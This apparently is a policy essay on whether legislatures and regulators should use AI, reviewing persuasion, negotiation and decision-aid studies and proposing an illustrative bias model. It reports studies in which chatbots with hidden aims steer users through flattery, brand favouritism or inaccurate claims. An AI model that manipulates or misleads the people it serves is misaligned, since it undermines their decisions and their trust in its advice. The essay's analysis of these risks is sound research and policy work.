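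A state senator who never uses AI could still pick up a definition from a model while working on a bill about children and chatbots. A trade group might ask a model to help with its submission, and the model might suggest that the law cover only products "marketed to" children, which would leave out a general chatbot that many children use. The senator might read that phrase in the submission, in a draft clause from the trade group, in a briefing by a consultant who asked a chatbot how to define the problem, or in the AI summary at the top of a search page. After seeing it in several places, the senator may take it for the accepted definition, even if it came from the same model every time.

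AI can influence members of Congress who don't use it, through their staff and colleagues. One Republican aide told The Washington Post that a subcommittee had used AI to help write questions for its members to ask at a hearing. A member who reads such a question aloud passes on its framing. While working on a housing bill that passed in 2026, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying single-family homes. Colleagues who voted on the bill may not have known he had done this.

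AI also seems to help submissions succeed with people who read them for a living. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, describes a study of complaints that consumers sent to companies. Complaints that AI had probably written won compensation 56% of the time, compared with 37% for the others. They also tended to be more polite, coherent and readable. The people who used AI may have had stronger cases, so AI may not explain the whole difference. But complaint handlers resemble officials more than most participants in persuasion research do, since they read such letters all day and have a reason to refuse.

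### How far AI arguments move people

The largest experiments come from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

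Some participants read only a 200-word message from the AI. A conversation was more persuasive than the message by 41% (2.9 points) for GPT-4o and by 52% (3.6 points) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message alone moved readers by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. An overseer who reads submissions but never chats with an advocate's AI would avoid only about a third of the effect.

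The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it just to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. A trade group therefore doesn't need to know much about an official to write an effective submission.

When the models gave more information, they also made more errors. Across all the conversations, 81% of their checkable claims were accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. If an official needs ten minutes to check a claim, checking all 22 would take more than three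 and a half hours. Telling a model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The study's 56 elite debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted views by 4.6 points more. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, did not significantly improve their results.

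The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. This is a good argument for page limits on submissions, which an office can impose without using AI.

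Most of the persuasive effect faded within months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. If a regulator reads a submission in spring and decides in winter, most of the submission's influence may be gone by then. But most of it will remain if a committee votes the next morning, and any clause the committee adopts will stay in force after its members' opinions have drifted back.

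### Whether officials would react in the same way

In the 2026 experiments, the experts tried to persuade members of the public taking online surveys. There seems to be no published experiment that measures how much AI-written or AI-led arguments sway legislators, regulators or judges.

Knowing more about an issue only slightly reduced AI's lead over human persuaders, from 7.0 points among participants who knew less to 5.4 points among those who knew more. But a tax specialist on a committee's staff knows far more about tax than even a well-informed survey participant.

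As with slanted assistants, party positions should make officials harder to persuade on familiar questions such as immigration than on technical definitions they have never considered. Officials also usually see submissions from the other side. But they may have to read a long submission to the end, whereas a survey participant can leave a dull conversation.

Officials probably have trouble spotting false claims too. In the 2026 experiments, people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). An expert would catch some errors from memory, but would have to look up a figure from an unfamiliar study to find out that a submission had it wrong.

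### When only one side has AI

No study seems to have tested an official without AI against an advocate who has it. The closest experiment, reported in *When AI Joins the Table*, involved 120 senior executives on negotiation courses in 2024. They played the roles of two law firms bargaining over the sale of a book collection. Those with AI could use it during an hour of preparation and one three-minute break.

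When only the buyer had AI, buyers got deals 48.2% better than their counterparts. When only the seller had it, the seller's advantage was 40.6%. When both had AI, their gains differed by 2.2%, and their combined gains were 84.4% higher than when neither had it. These percentages are rough because there were only 15 negotiations for each arrangement, but when only one side had AI, that side did better whether it was buying or selling.

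This supports the critics of AI-free rules in cases where overseers bargain, such as when a committee and a trade group exchange concessions on a bill. The executives used AI mostly before they met, so a committee facing well-prepared lobbyists might not realise that the lobbyists had used AI. The finding on combined gains is harder to apply. Two law firms can split whatever value they create, but a deal that suits both the committee and the trade group may harm consumers, who take no part in the negotiation.

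*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) seems more encouraging for people who abstain from AI. In its experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In each game, all three players could use the same kind of AI help: an "Advisor" that recommended moves, a "Coach" that commented on moves the player had planned, or a "Delegate" that made moves itself. Players decided privately at each turn whether to use it. In the Delegate games, players who never used AI for their own offers gained 21.6% more than players in earlier games without any AI, perhaps because other people's AI made them better offers.

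But the 21.6% gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The players who avoided AI did so by choice and may have been better bargainers to begin with. Everyone in a group also had access to the same help, so the experiment can't show what happens when a rule bars one player from using AI while the others use it freely.

Access to AI may not be enough to close a gap. Players with the Coach changed their planned offers only 30.5% of the time after getting its comments. The quality of the AI may matter too. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that AI agents differ widely in negotiating skill, so a legislature with a basic approved chatbot could still be at a disadvantage against a company with a better one.

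A trial in a real market could give firmer evidence. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Deng, 2026) registers a plan for buyers to contact sellers 2,000 times on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace. A quarter of the contacts would involve no AI, and in the rest buyers would get information from AI or use messages it wrote. The registration does not include results.

### Assistants that help people resist

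An overseer could use AI to find weaknesses in an advocate's case. Whether this helps would depend on the assistant's aims, as it did in the index fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues. In the experiment, 63.7% of investors without advice chose the better of the two funds.

| Adviser | Chose well when the adviser promoted the better fund | Chose well when the adviser promoted the worse fund |
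|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no sponsor named | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person paid to promote one fund | 80.1% | 48.8% |

If the chatbot with no named sponsor promotes the better fund with probability q, the share of people who choose well is 87.2q + 34.4(1 − q) percent. This is higher than the 63.7% who choose well without an adviser only when q is above about 0.55, so an adviser that is right slightly more often than a coin toss would leave investors no better off. When asked which fund was better, without being told to promote either, the same model was right 99% of the time. An honest assistant could have helped a great deal, but each investor had only one adviser, so the experiment doesn't show whether a good assistant can protect people from a bad one.

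*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a separate program that monitored conversations could protect people from a chatbot's steering. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. When the program warned people as the steering happened, they followed the steered recommendations 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people without the program. Briefing people on manipulation in advance did not significantly help, and neither did making them write a response to each warning.

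Across all the groups, 80% of people did not flag a single manipulative message, so the warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at detecting manipulation. This is a problem for an office that relies on an annual training session. But each group had only about 30 people, and the program monitored a chatbot rather than a lobbyist's submission. Earlier research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues review also found that mistaken warnings can turn people away from accurate information.

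People can also fail to benefit from an accurate assistant. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who answered difficult factual questions with AI did worse than the AI did alone. Some participants also saw the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This seemed to help in the rare cases where the AI was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

A committee can also get arguments for both sides without AI by setting rival groups against each other, as Wagner suggests. An AI assistant could be most useful on subjects where no rival group comes forward.

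### Whether known advocacy puts readers on guard

Defenders of abstention can accept that overseers who don't use AI will still read text written with it, and argue that the source matters. Officials can discount a gas company's submission because they know what the company wants, but they may be less suspicious of their own chatbot.

There is good evidence that people come to trust a helpful tool. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a record of being helpful raised AI's success rate at persuading people from 74% to 90%, but raised human persuaders' rate only from 50% to 51%. An official who has used a chatbot successfully for months may therefore be especially easy for it to mislead.

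An AI tool doesn't need sophisticated tactics to exploit this trust. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. Agents with hidden aims swayed people's decisions, and they could be as effective without established psychological tactics as with them.

Suspicion also makes AI less persuasive, but not by much. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Americans read a message about possible political bias in AI before a short conversation with ChatGPT. The strongest message made the chatbot 28% less persuasive. If knowing who sent a submission had the same effect, a submission that would have moved an official by 7 points would still move the official by about 5.

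Disclosing the bank's interest did not make its chatbot less persuasive in the index fund experiment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect of a chatbot's promotions. However, the investors knew only that the bank had an interest in their choice, not which fund it wanted them to pick. Officials usually know which result a gas company wants, so they are better able to discount its arguments.

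An overseer who knows that AI wrote an argument may still not know whose interests it serves. According to Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. But people may treat an opponent worse if they think it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people divided points in groups of three, and some were labelled as AI to the other players. All the players were people, but those labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human in the same groups. The gap was similar when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person.

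This gives advocates a reason to hide their use of AI, at least when they negotiate. A disclosure rule might therefore get few honest answers. Asking who paid for a submission is likely to be more useful, because readers would then know which claims to doubt.

The defenders' reply is strongest for a submission that arrives under a company's name and much weaker for a memo from a trusted aide. If the aide took the memo's three options from a chatbot, the overseer has no reason to suspect the list, and a rule against AI in the office may make the list look even safer.

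### AI use that staff don't report

Some staff use AI even where their office restricts it. A Republican press secretary whose office strictly limits AI use told The Washington Post that she had recently caught her press assistant breaking the rules. She also thought it unfair that other offices gained an advantage from AI, and said hers could "churn out so many op-eds" with looser limits. Such competition gives staff a reason to break a ban even if they agree with its purpose.

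Others don't know where the limits are. A former senior House staffer said that his office had subscribed to ChatGPT and Claude and had "a free-for-all", and that he wasn't sure what the rules were. Another aide had exported years of text messages and all his phone contacts to a personal Claude account. He knew not to enter constituents' data but didn't know all the other rules. These two accounts don't show how common such use is. Congress would struggle to find out, because it mostly relies on staff to report violations by themselves or their colleagues.

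A ban that staff partly ignore can reduce AI's influence but make the remaining influence harder to manage. In an office that produces 20 memos a week, staff might openly use AI for eight and label them. At 15 minutes each, the member could check those eight for missing options and unsupported claims in two hours. If a ban cut AI use in half, four memos would still contain its suggestions, but they would be unlabelled. To be sure of catching them, the member would have to check all 20, which would take five hours. The member would probably check none, because the office officially doesn't use AI.

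The ban still does better in this example if the member would not have checked the labelled memos, since four unchecked memos are better than eight. It does worse if the labels would have led the member to check them properly. So an office considering a ban needs to know how many staff would obey it and what its members do when they learn that AI helped write a memo.

Hidden use also makes mistakes harder to trace. Suppose a definition in a new law excludes the products the law was meant to cover. An office that keeps the prompts and answers behind its drafts can find out whether a chatbot suggested the wording, then look for the same problem in other bills. If an aide used a personal account and deleted the conversation, the office may blame careless drafting and never check the other bills.

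Senator Elissa Slotkin gave a similar reason for letting her staff use AI within limits, saying she wouldn't pretend her young staff weren't going to find new ways to use it. Her unannounced spot checks could catch some misuse on office computers, but they are much less likely to catch an aide who asks a chatbot for ideas on a personal phone and types up the answer as a memo.

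## Competition with other governments

The press secretary who resented other offices' use of AI worried about falling behind them. Governments can worry about each other in the same way, but whether a country loses anything by making law without AI depends on what the two governments are doing.

If two countries negotiate how to split a fishing quota, a better-prepared delegation can win a larger share at the other's expense. If both write rules for chatbots, the one that finishes first may set a standard that companies and other governments adopt. But if each revises its own inheritance law, the one that finishes first does the other no harm.

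### The Emirati plan

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a "regulatory intelligence ecosystem", which would use AI to link the country's laws with court rulings, official procedures and public services, follow legal changes abroad and regularly suggest amendments. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system would speed up lawmaking, from research to enactment, "by up to 70 percent".

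The announcement gave no baseline, and the 70% figure is ambiguous. A law that used to take 100 days would take 30 if the time falls by 70%, or about 59 if the government works 70% faster.

Nineteen months later, in November 2026, Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said the government was still developing the system and hoped to give it to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). WAM, the state news agency, describes the 70% as an aim in its report of the same speech, *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026). Neither report includes a measured saving.

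The Emirates can also change its laws quickly without the system. UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the country had updated 90% of its federal legislation, while the system was still in development. The Federal National Council is largely advisory, and not having to win a vote in an elected parliament probably saves the government more time than any drafting tool could.

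Presight, part of the Emirati AI group G42, and the consultancy PwC worked with the UAE government on a white paper about the system. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) quotes executives from both companies calling the project a global benchmark. Both companies could sell similar work to other governments, so their praise is weak evidence that the system works.

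### Tools in use in Brazil and Italy

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies launched its Ulysses AI programme in 2018. The programme sends each drafting request to a suitable group of the Chamber's lawyers, finds earlier bills with a similar meaning and groups overlapping amendments. In December 2025 the Chamber added an internal chatbot, access to models such as Claude and GPT, and tools that flag possible conflicts with the constitution.

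The Chamber of Deputies' drafting office receives more than 20,000 requests a year, according to Apolitical's *How the Chamber of Deputies uses AI across high-volume legislative tasks*, a case study written with help from AI. The case study also reports that nobody has measured or published any gain in efficiency or accuracy from using AI. The Chamber's annual report for 2025, *Relatório de Gestão*, describes the AI programme's aims but gives no measured results.

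The same report suggests that drafting is not what holds up Brazilian laws. The Chamber's advisers prepared 9,102 draft proposals in 2025. The full Chamber voted on 316 proposals, and committees gave final approval to another 670, so there were about nine drafts for every proposal decided. The comparison is rough because some drafts may have been amendments and others may never have been introduced. Still, faster drafting would do little for a chamber that already has far more drafts than it can vote on.

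In October 2025, members of the special committee on AI in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies said that the country lagged behind others and had to regulate faster, according to Correio Braziliense's *País segue na retaguarda da IA* (2025). The committee already had a text for an AI law but ended the year without voting on it, as Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) reports.

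Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented three AI prototypes in July 2025, according to AGI's *I tre prototipi che portano l'intelligenza artificiale in Parlamento* (2025). Norma helps staff analyse legislation, and DepuChat answers the public's questions about deputies' work. MSE lets deputies edit the text of a bill directly and turns their changes into an amendment in the proper form. A chatbot answers questions using documents on the bill, including evidence from hearings. Anna Ascani, the Chamber vice-president who leads the project, said in Fanpage.it's *L’intelligenza artificiale arriva alla Camera* that the tools should be released only once they were almost completely reliable.

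In November 2026 the Chamber had nearly 7,000 amendments to the 2027 budget to process. Adnkronos' *Manovra 2027, quasi 7mila emendamenti* reports that the Chamber's new tools save time and eliminate errors, but gives no figures for either. The article also covers Geo-Camera, an app for filing and sorting amendments, but leaves unclear how much of the sorting is done by AI.

| Legislature or government | What it has | Evidence of time saved |
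|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | A law-drafting system still in development in November 2026 | A target of up to 70% |
| Brazil's Chamber of Deputies | Several tools in daily work | No published measurement |
| Italy's Chamber of Deputies | Prototypes, one of which helps write amendments | Claims without figures |

A government that fears the speed of these three rivals is reacting mostly to their ambition to lead the world. The Emirates calls its system the first of its kind, the Brazilian Chamber's director-general wants the Chamber to become a global reference point, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi told the Italian Chamber that it was already at the forefront worldwide.

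### Setting the standard first

Regulating first helps a government only if others follow its rules, and they often do so for reasons other than timing. The European Union's data protection regulation took 51 months from its proposal in January 2012 to its adoption in April 2016. Brazil and many other countries still used it as a model, and companies around the world complied because they wanted European customers. If AI had cut three months from the drafting, the EU would have finished about 6% sooner without changing the size of its market.

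China regulated generative AI much faster than the EU. It published draft rules in April 2023 and put the final version into force that August, a year before the EU's AI Act took effect. Government agencies issued the rules without needing a legislative vote. China's speed reflects this short procedure and doesn't show that AI helped draft them.

An early law can also become outdated. One member of Brazil's AI committee said that generative AI had already changed the debate by the time the bill reached the Chamber. Ascani argued in Adnkronos' *Ai, Ascani* that outdated laws on innovation do more harm than no laws, although she thinks the approach in the EU's AI Act is right. A country that regulates later can learn from the first country's mistakes.

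A rule against using AI therefore puts a government at little disadvantage in the race to set a standard, unless the race is very close or drafting is the main source of delay. The disadvantage could be larger later, when legislators need to find and amend every clause that a new technology has made obsolete.

### What a slow law buys

Much of the time a bill spends in a legislature goes to consultation and debate. People the bill would affect need time to hear about it, work out what it means for them and object. Those who lose the argument have more reason to accept the law if they had a fair chance to change it. Delay also gives the effects of skilled persuasion time to fade, as most of the effect did within months in the experiments on AI and human persuaders.

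Suppose a bill takes 12 months, three of them for research and drafting. A drafting tool that did this work instantly would save 25% of the time. To save 70%, the government would also have to cut 5.4 months from the other nine, when people outside the drafting office have their say.

Some delays have no such value. While a bill waits four months for a drafter to become available, nobody gets a chance to comment on it, so the public loses nothing if AI shortens the wait. Other delays are deliberate obstruction. In September 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used an algorithm to generate 82,730,460 amendments to a constitutional reform. Reading them at one second each would have taken more than two and a half years. The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, ruled nearly all of them inadmissible without needing AI.

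Laws made quickly may also need more repair. Philip Wallach, who warned about careless use of AI in US rulemaking, told Stokel-Walker that governments can't favour speed too heavily over quality. Whether haste is worthwhile depends on how much damage a bad law does. If a government cuts a 12-month process by 70%, a sound law takes effect 8.4 months earlier. But haste might also add a 30% chance of a serious defect that takes ten months to fix. If a sound law does one unit of good a month and a defective one does h units of harm, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 × (1 + h), or 3 + 3h. Haste is worthwhile only if this is less than the 8.4 units gained by acting earlier, so h must be below 1.8.

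A tax relief that mistakenly leaves out a few people might pass that test, but a law that lets police detain the wrong people probably would not. The speed of other countries is not part of the test, so a neighbour's faster reform is not a good reason for a legislature to use AI on its inheritance law, though it may have other good reasons, such as finding errors.

### Using rivals as a reason

People who warn about rivals often confuse lawmaking with the AI industry. In December 2026 Ascani warned that Europe could become a colony of China or the United States, pointing out that Italy invests a few million in AI while others invest hundreds of billions. That is a reason for Europe to worry about its companies and research, but it doesn't show that the Italian parliament needs to pass laws faster. Ascani herself concluded that legislators should understand the technology better.

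People could also use the fear of falling behind other governments to argue against public consultation, legal review or rules on secrecy, because all of them take time and a rival might do without them. Since this argument applies to every safeguard, it can't help a government decide which ones to keep. Suppose a legislature hears of the Emirates' 70% target and cuts its consultations from 12 weeks to four in order to keep up. The public would lose eight weeks of consultation because of a target that the Emirates has not shown it can meet. Other legislatures could then cite that cut as a reason to make their own.

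Vaintrob worries about a similar spiral in the use of AI itself. Other nations might see the US government's adoption of AI as a threat and speed up their own, which could start an increasingly reckless race. This risk is greatest for military and intelligence systems, while other nations are unlikely to feel threatened by a parliament that uses AI to sort amendments.

Adopting AI to keep up with a rival country can also make a government more dependent on that rival. Italy's parliamentary tools use existing large language models, and Brazilian staff have access to models from American companies. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School, told Stokel-Walker that if AI were central to making decisions, an outage, a sudden change to a model or pressure from a supplier could alter them. If the supplier is in the rival country, that country's government may be able to apply the same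 pressure.

### When someone else sets the deadline

A delegation at an international conference can't give itself another month to study a text, as a legislature usually can. If the chair circulates a new text at midnight and reopens the talks at nine, a delegation that hasn't read it must either accept wording it doesn't understand or object without knowing why.

Small delegations lose the most by working without AI. Suppose a climate conference has eight groups negotiating at once, and each produces 30 pages of revised text every evening. Reading all 240 pages at three minutes a page takes 12 hours. A delegation of three would need four hours per person after a full day of meetings, while a delegation of 60 would need 12 minutes per person. If both use an AI tool that picks out the changes that affect their country and cuts the reading by three-quarters, each member of the small delegation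 saves three hours a night, and each member of the large one saves nine minutes.

AI can't do all the work of the missing people. Three delegates can still attend only three of the eight meetings, and a comparison of texts won't show which country hinted at a compromise in the corridor. The tool might also miss a change, so someone has to check the most important clauses.

The experiment in which executives bargained over a book collection supports the same conclusion, since the side with AI got much better deals when the other had none. Selling books is far simpler than agreeing a treaty, and governments can often find terms that benefit both. But an AI-free rule clearly puts a delegation at a disadvantage in negotiation, because losing time can lead it to make concessions to its rival.

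Negotiators also have unusually good reasons to restrict which tools they use. A delegation that pastes its fallback position into an outside chatbot could lose far more than it gains from faster reading, especially if the chatbot's company is based in the country the delegation is negotiating with. The tool in this example needs only the text the chair has already sent to everyone, so a delegation could bar AI from its own strategy papers and still save most of the time.

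If banks are failing or an attack has shut down hospitals' computers, a government may have only a weekend to write emergency rules that would normally take a year. An office that has always worked without AI may then adopt it in the kind of rush Vaintrob warns about. Vaintrob recommends preparing teams of AI experts whom the government can borrow in a crisis, along with a few light safeguards, because agencies under pressure tend to drop burdensome ones. A drafting office could prepare similarly by practising on old emergency bills, where it already knows which clauses later needed repair.

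## Rules between a full ban and free use

A drafting office can practise with AI on old emergency bills without using it on live ones. This is one of many possible rules between a full ban and free use. Vaintrob argues that broad restrictions can block valuable and fairly safe uses, and that a blanket push for adoption can override important safeguards for a negligible gain. A simple model helps to compare the rules in between.

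### Two sources of bias

The model's numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them in a real office. Bias is how far a conclusion lies from the one the office would have reached with unlimited time and no outside influence, and the model expresses it in points. In the model, the office examines some matters itself and accepts an advocate's account of the rest.

- r0 is the share of matters the office can examine itself without AI.
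- r1 is the share it can examine with AI.
- b is the bias it takes from advocates on each matter it doesn't examine.
- u is the share of matters on which it consults AI.
- a is the bias that each consultation adds.

The average bias per matter is (1 − r0)·b without AI and (1 − r1)·b + u·a with it. Abstaining is therefore better only if

u·a > (r1 − r0)·b

Suppose r0 is 0.5, r1 is 0.8, b is 10 and the office consults AI on everything, so u is 1. Without AI, the average bias is 5 points. With AI, the advocates' share of the bias falls to 2 points, so the office should use AI if each consultation adds less than 3 points and abstain if each adds more. For example, the total is 4 points if each consultation adds 2, and 6 points if each adds 4.

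Critics of AI-free rules mostly discuss the right-hand side of the inequality, and defenders the left. Both quantities can vary a lot with the task. If checking the AI's output uses up most of the time it saves, r1 might be only 0.55, and the office should abstain once a exceeds 0.5.

The model leaves out lost skill. If staff who rely on AI gradually get worse at reading bills, r1 might fall from 0.8 to 0.7. With a at 2, the total would rise to 5 and the advantage over abstaining would disappear. r0 would probably fall too, which the office would notice when its tool stopped working.

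It also adds the two biases together, although they sometimes cancel out. For example, an assistant that flatters a strict regulator may offset some of a developer's lobbying. The biases are least likely to cancel when the developer doing the lobbying also supplies the assistant, because the assistant may share the developer's assumptions and miss the weak points in its submissions. If that happens on a quarter of the matters the office thinks it has examined, the true r1 is 0.6, and with a = 2 the total is 6 instead of 4.

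Finally, the model treats all matters as equally important, so an office should apply it separately to routine tasks and to decisions that are hard to reverse.

### What each rule changes

The table compares each rule with free use of AI.

| Rule | Share examined (r1) | Use of AI (u) | Bias per use (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for searching and checking only | Somewhat lower | Same or lower | Much lower |
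| Own view before AI | Lower, because it takes time | Same | Lower |
| Separate AI unit | Depends on the unit's size | None by deciders, who still read its reports | Lower if deciders also see the sources |
| Public or audited tools | Lower if the tools are worse | Same | Lower if audits look for slant |
| Several models | Slightly lower | Same matters, more answers | Lower only where the models differ |
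| Logs and disclosure | Slightly lower | Perhaps lower | Lower only if someone acts on them |
| More staff instead of AI | r0 rises instead | None | None |
| Limits on advocates | Higher if submissions get shorter | Same | Same, but b falls |

### Searching and checking only

Staged use works best when most of the bias comes from a few steps. Suppose free use adds 4 points of bias, mainly because the AI suggests which options to consider. If the office lets AI search and check but not frame or decide, a might fall to 1 and r1 to 0.7. The total would then be 4 points, compared with 5 for abstaining and 6 for free use.

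The Los Angeles court files and the writing experiments support this division. AI helped reviewers check fixed requirements, while slanted suggestions changed what people wrote about. But no trial has tested the whole rule in a policy office.

A tool used to check proposals can also shape them. Townhall's *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (2026) describes the Byrd Bot, which a group of conservative House Republicans developed. It tests proposals against the Byrd Rule, which lets senators remove non-budgetary provisions from certain budget bills. It also suggests changes to the text. If it flagged a ban on a product as breaking the rule and suggested a tax instead, a staffer who accepted the suggestion would change the policy while fixing a procedural problem.

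An office could prevent this by switching off the suggestions, or by having staff write their own fix before seeing the tool's. Searching needs a similar safeguard, because a tool that returns ten documents also leaves others out. Staff can run a few ordinary keyword searches to look for documents the tool missed.

### Writing one's own view first

Another rule lets staff use AI for anything, but only after they have written down their own view. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested the effect of starting without AI. They asked 393 people to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic question, using a set of documents that differed in relevance, reliability and point of view. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of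 it.

With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than those who had it from the start. With 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. The extra time greatly helped people who started without it but hardly helped the others. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking varied little between the groups, so an office can't rely on staff to notice which approach works for them.

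This supports starting alone when there is enough time. It is weaker evidence for adding AI afterwards, because the people who did better with 30 minutes included those who never had a chatbot. The participants also weren't officials, who may already know the subject.

Writing down a view before seeing the AI's advice doesn't remove its influence either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, experts estimated a percentage from tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final answer. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, so an expert who first said 40% would typically end up near 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 60%. The advice influenced experts whether it would improve their answer or make it worse, and the effect seemed stronger under time stress.

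If the rule cuts a from 4 to 2 but takes enough time to lower r1 from 0.8 to 0.7, the total is 5 points, no better than abstaining. The rule therefore suits a few important decisions better than a day with 60 amendments. The office also has to keep the first version, because someone who has read a persuasive answer may not remember that they once thought differently.

### A separate unit that uses AI

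An office can also have a small unit use AI to read submissions and search for evidence, then report to decision-makers who don't use it. The unit can learn its tools' faults and keep proper records, which is harder when 400 aides each use a chatbot in their own way. Members of Congress who avoid AI while their staff use it already work a little like this, though usually without labels or agreed rules.

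The unit's report could pass the AI's framing on to deciders who think they have avoided it. What they read first may matter a lot. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants saw each product's description, then read customer reviews and an AI summary in either order, rating the product at each stage. Some summaries were positive and others negative, and they sometimes contradicted the reviews.

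The first source people read anchored their opinion. AI summaries had more influence when they came before the reviews, while reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more.

Choosing a dog leash for an imaginary friend, as shoppers did in the experiment, is very different from choosing a liability rule in a committee, but the result suggests a simple precaution. The unit can put a few original submissions, or key pages from them, before its summary. If decision-makers have already read the summary, the originals may still change their minds, as the reviews did in the experiment. Someone other than the AI should choose at least some of the pages, or they will reflect the same selection as the summary.

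A legislature could test such a unit by having it prepare two reports on the same submissions, one with AI and one without. If deciders who read different versions consistently reached different conclusions, the difference would be a rough measure of how much AI influence reaches them.

### Publicly run tools

A government that runs its own AI tool can control the tool's instructions, records and updates, and no supplier can see what officials ask. The American Governance Institute's *Legislative branch appropriations documents* lists a 2026 request from Lorelei Kelly of the Public Good Group for money to build public-interest AI tools for Congress. The Congressional Research Service wants an extra $1.6 million a year for more specialised, confidential models and five data scientists and AI developers, according to FedScoop. Its parent body, the Library of Congress, asked for $5.4 million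 for a platform where the service could train models on confidential congressional data.

Wilson advised the House subcommittee against paying for custom models through the usual multiyear contracts, because commercial models improve so fast that the custom ones would be badly out of date when finished. Wilson also doubted that the research service would use an expensive platform if the service refused to tolerate a single error.

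In the model, a public tool that cuts *a* from 4 to 1 but examines only 60% of matters gives a total of 5, the same as abstaining. At 70% the total is 4. A public tool can be worse than the best commercial one, but it must let staff get through clearly more work than they could alone. Governments can narrow the gap between public and commercial tools by running someone else's open model on their own computers.

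### Caputo's dossier and audits

Independent audits let an office keep a commercial tool and check it. Caputo proposes that US agencies prepare a "Model and System Dossier" for each new AI system they rely on when making rules or deciding cases. It would become part of the official record that courts review. If an agency used AI to sort 20,000 comments on gas heaters, for example, the dossier would cover:

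- the system's purpose, and whether a person reviews each result
- the data it learned from and the data it processes
- how accurately it sorts comments, including those from different groups of people
- attempts to make it fail, such as comments written to fool it
- how the agency will notice if it gets worse
- what the agency can reconstruct about the reasons for a result
- every change of version, and why the agency made it
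- the official responsible for it
- limits in the supplier's contract, including anything the supplier keeps secret

The amount of detail in the documentation would depend on the stakes. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need much more than one that sorts the mail.

Two further rules would give the dossier legal force. First, if an update significantly changed the system's results, its reasoning or how it treats different groups, the agency would have to announce the change and explain its likely effects. An update that altered the rule in practice would need the full process for amending a rule. Second, if the agency followed the audit standards, courts would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable, which Caputo calls "deference to audit". A company or citizen could still win by showing a particular flaw, such as a bias that the tests had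 missed.

Accuracy audits could miss the kind of bias the model describes. A tool may sort every comment correctly and still lead an official to see a safety rule mainly as a cost. Auditors would also have to test how the tool changes people's conclusions, for example by having officials work through past cases with versions slanted in different ways. Caputo asks agencies to explain the value choices built into a system, because officials could otherwise present a political decision as a technical result. But an aide's casual request to a chatbot for ideas might never require a dossier. The proposal covers only agencies, so Congress would need its own rules.

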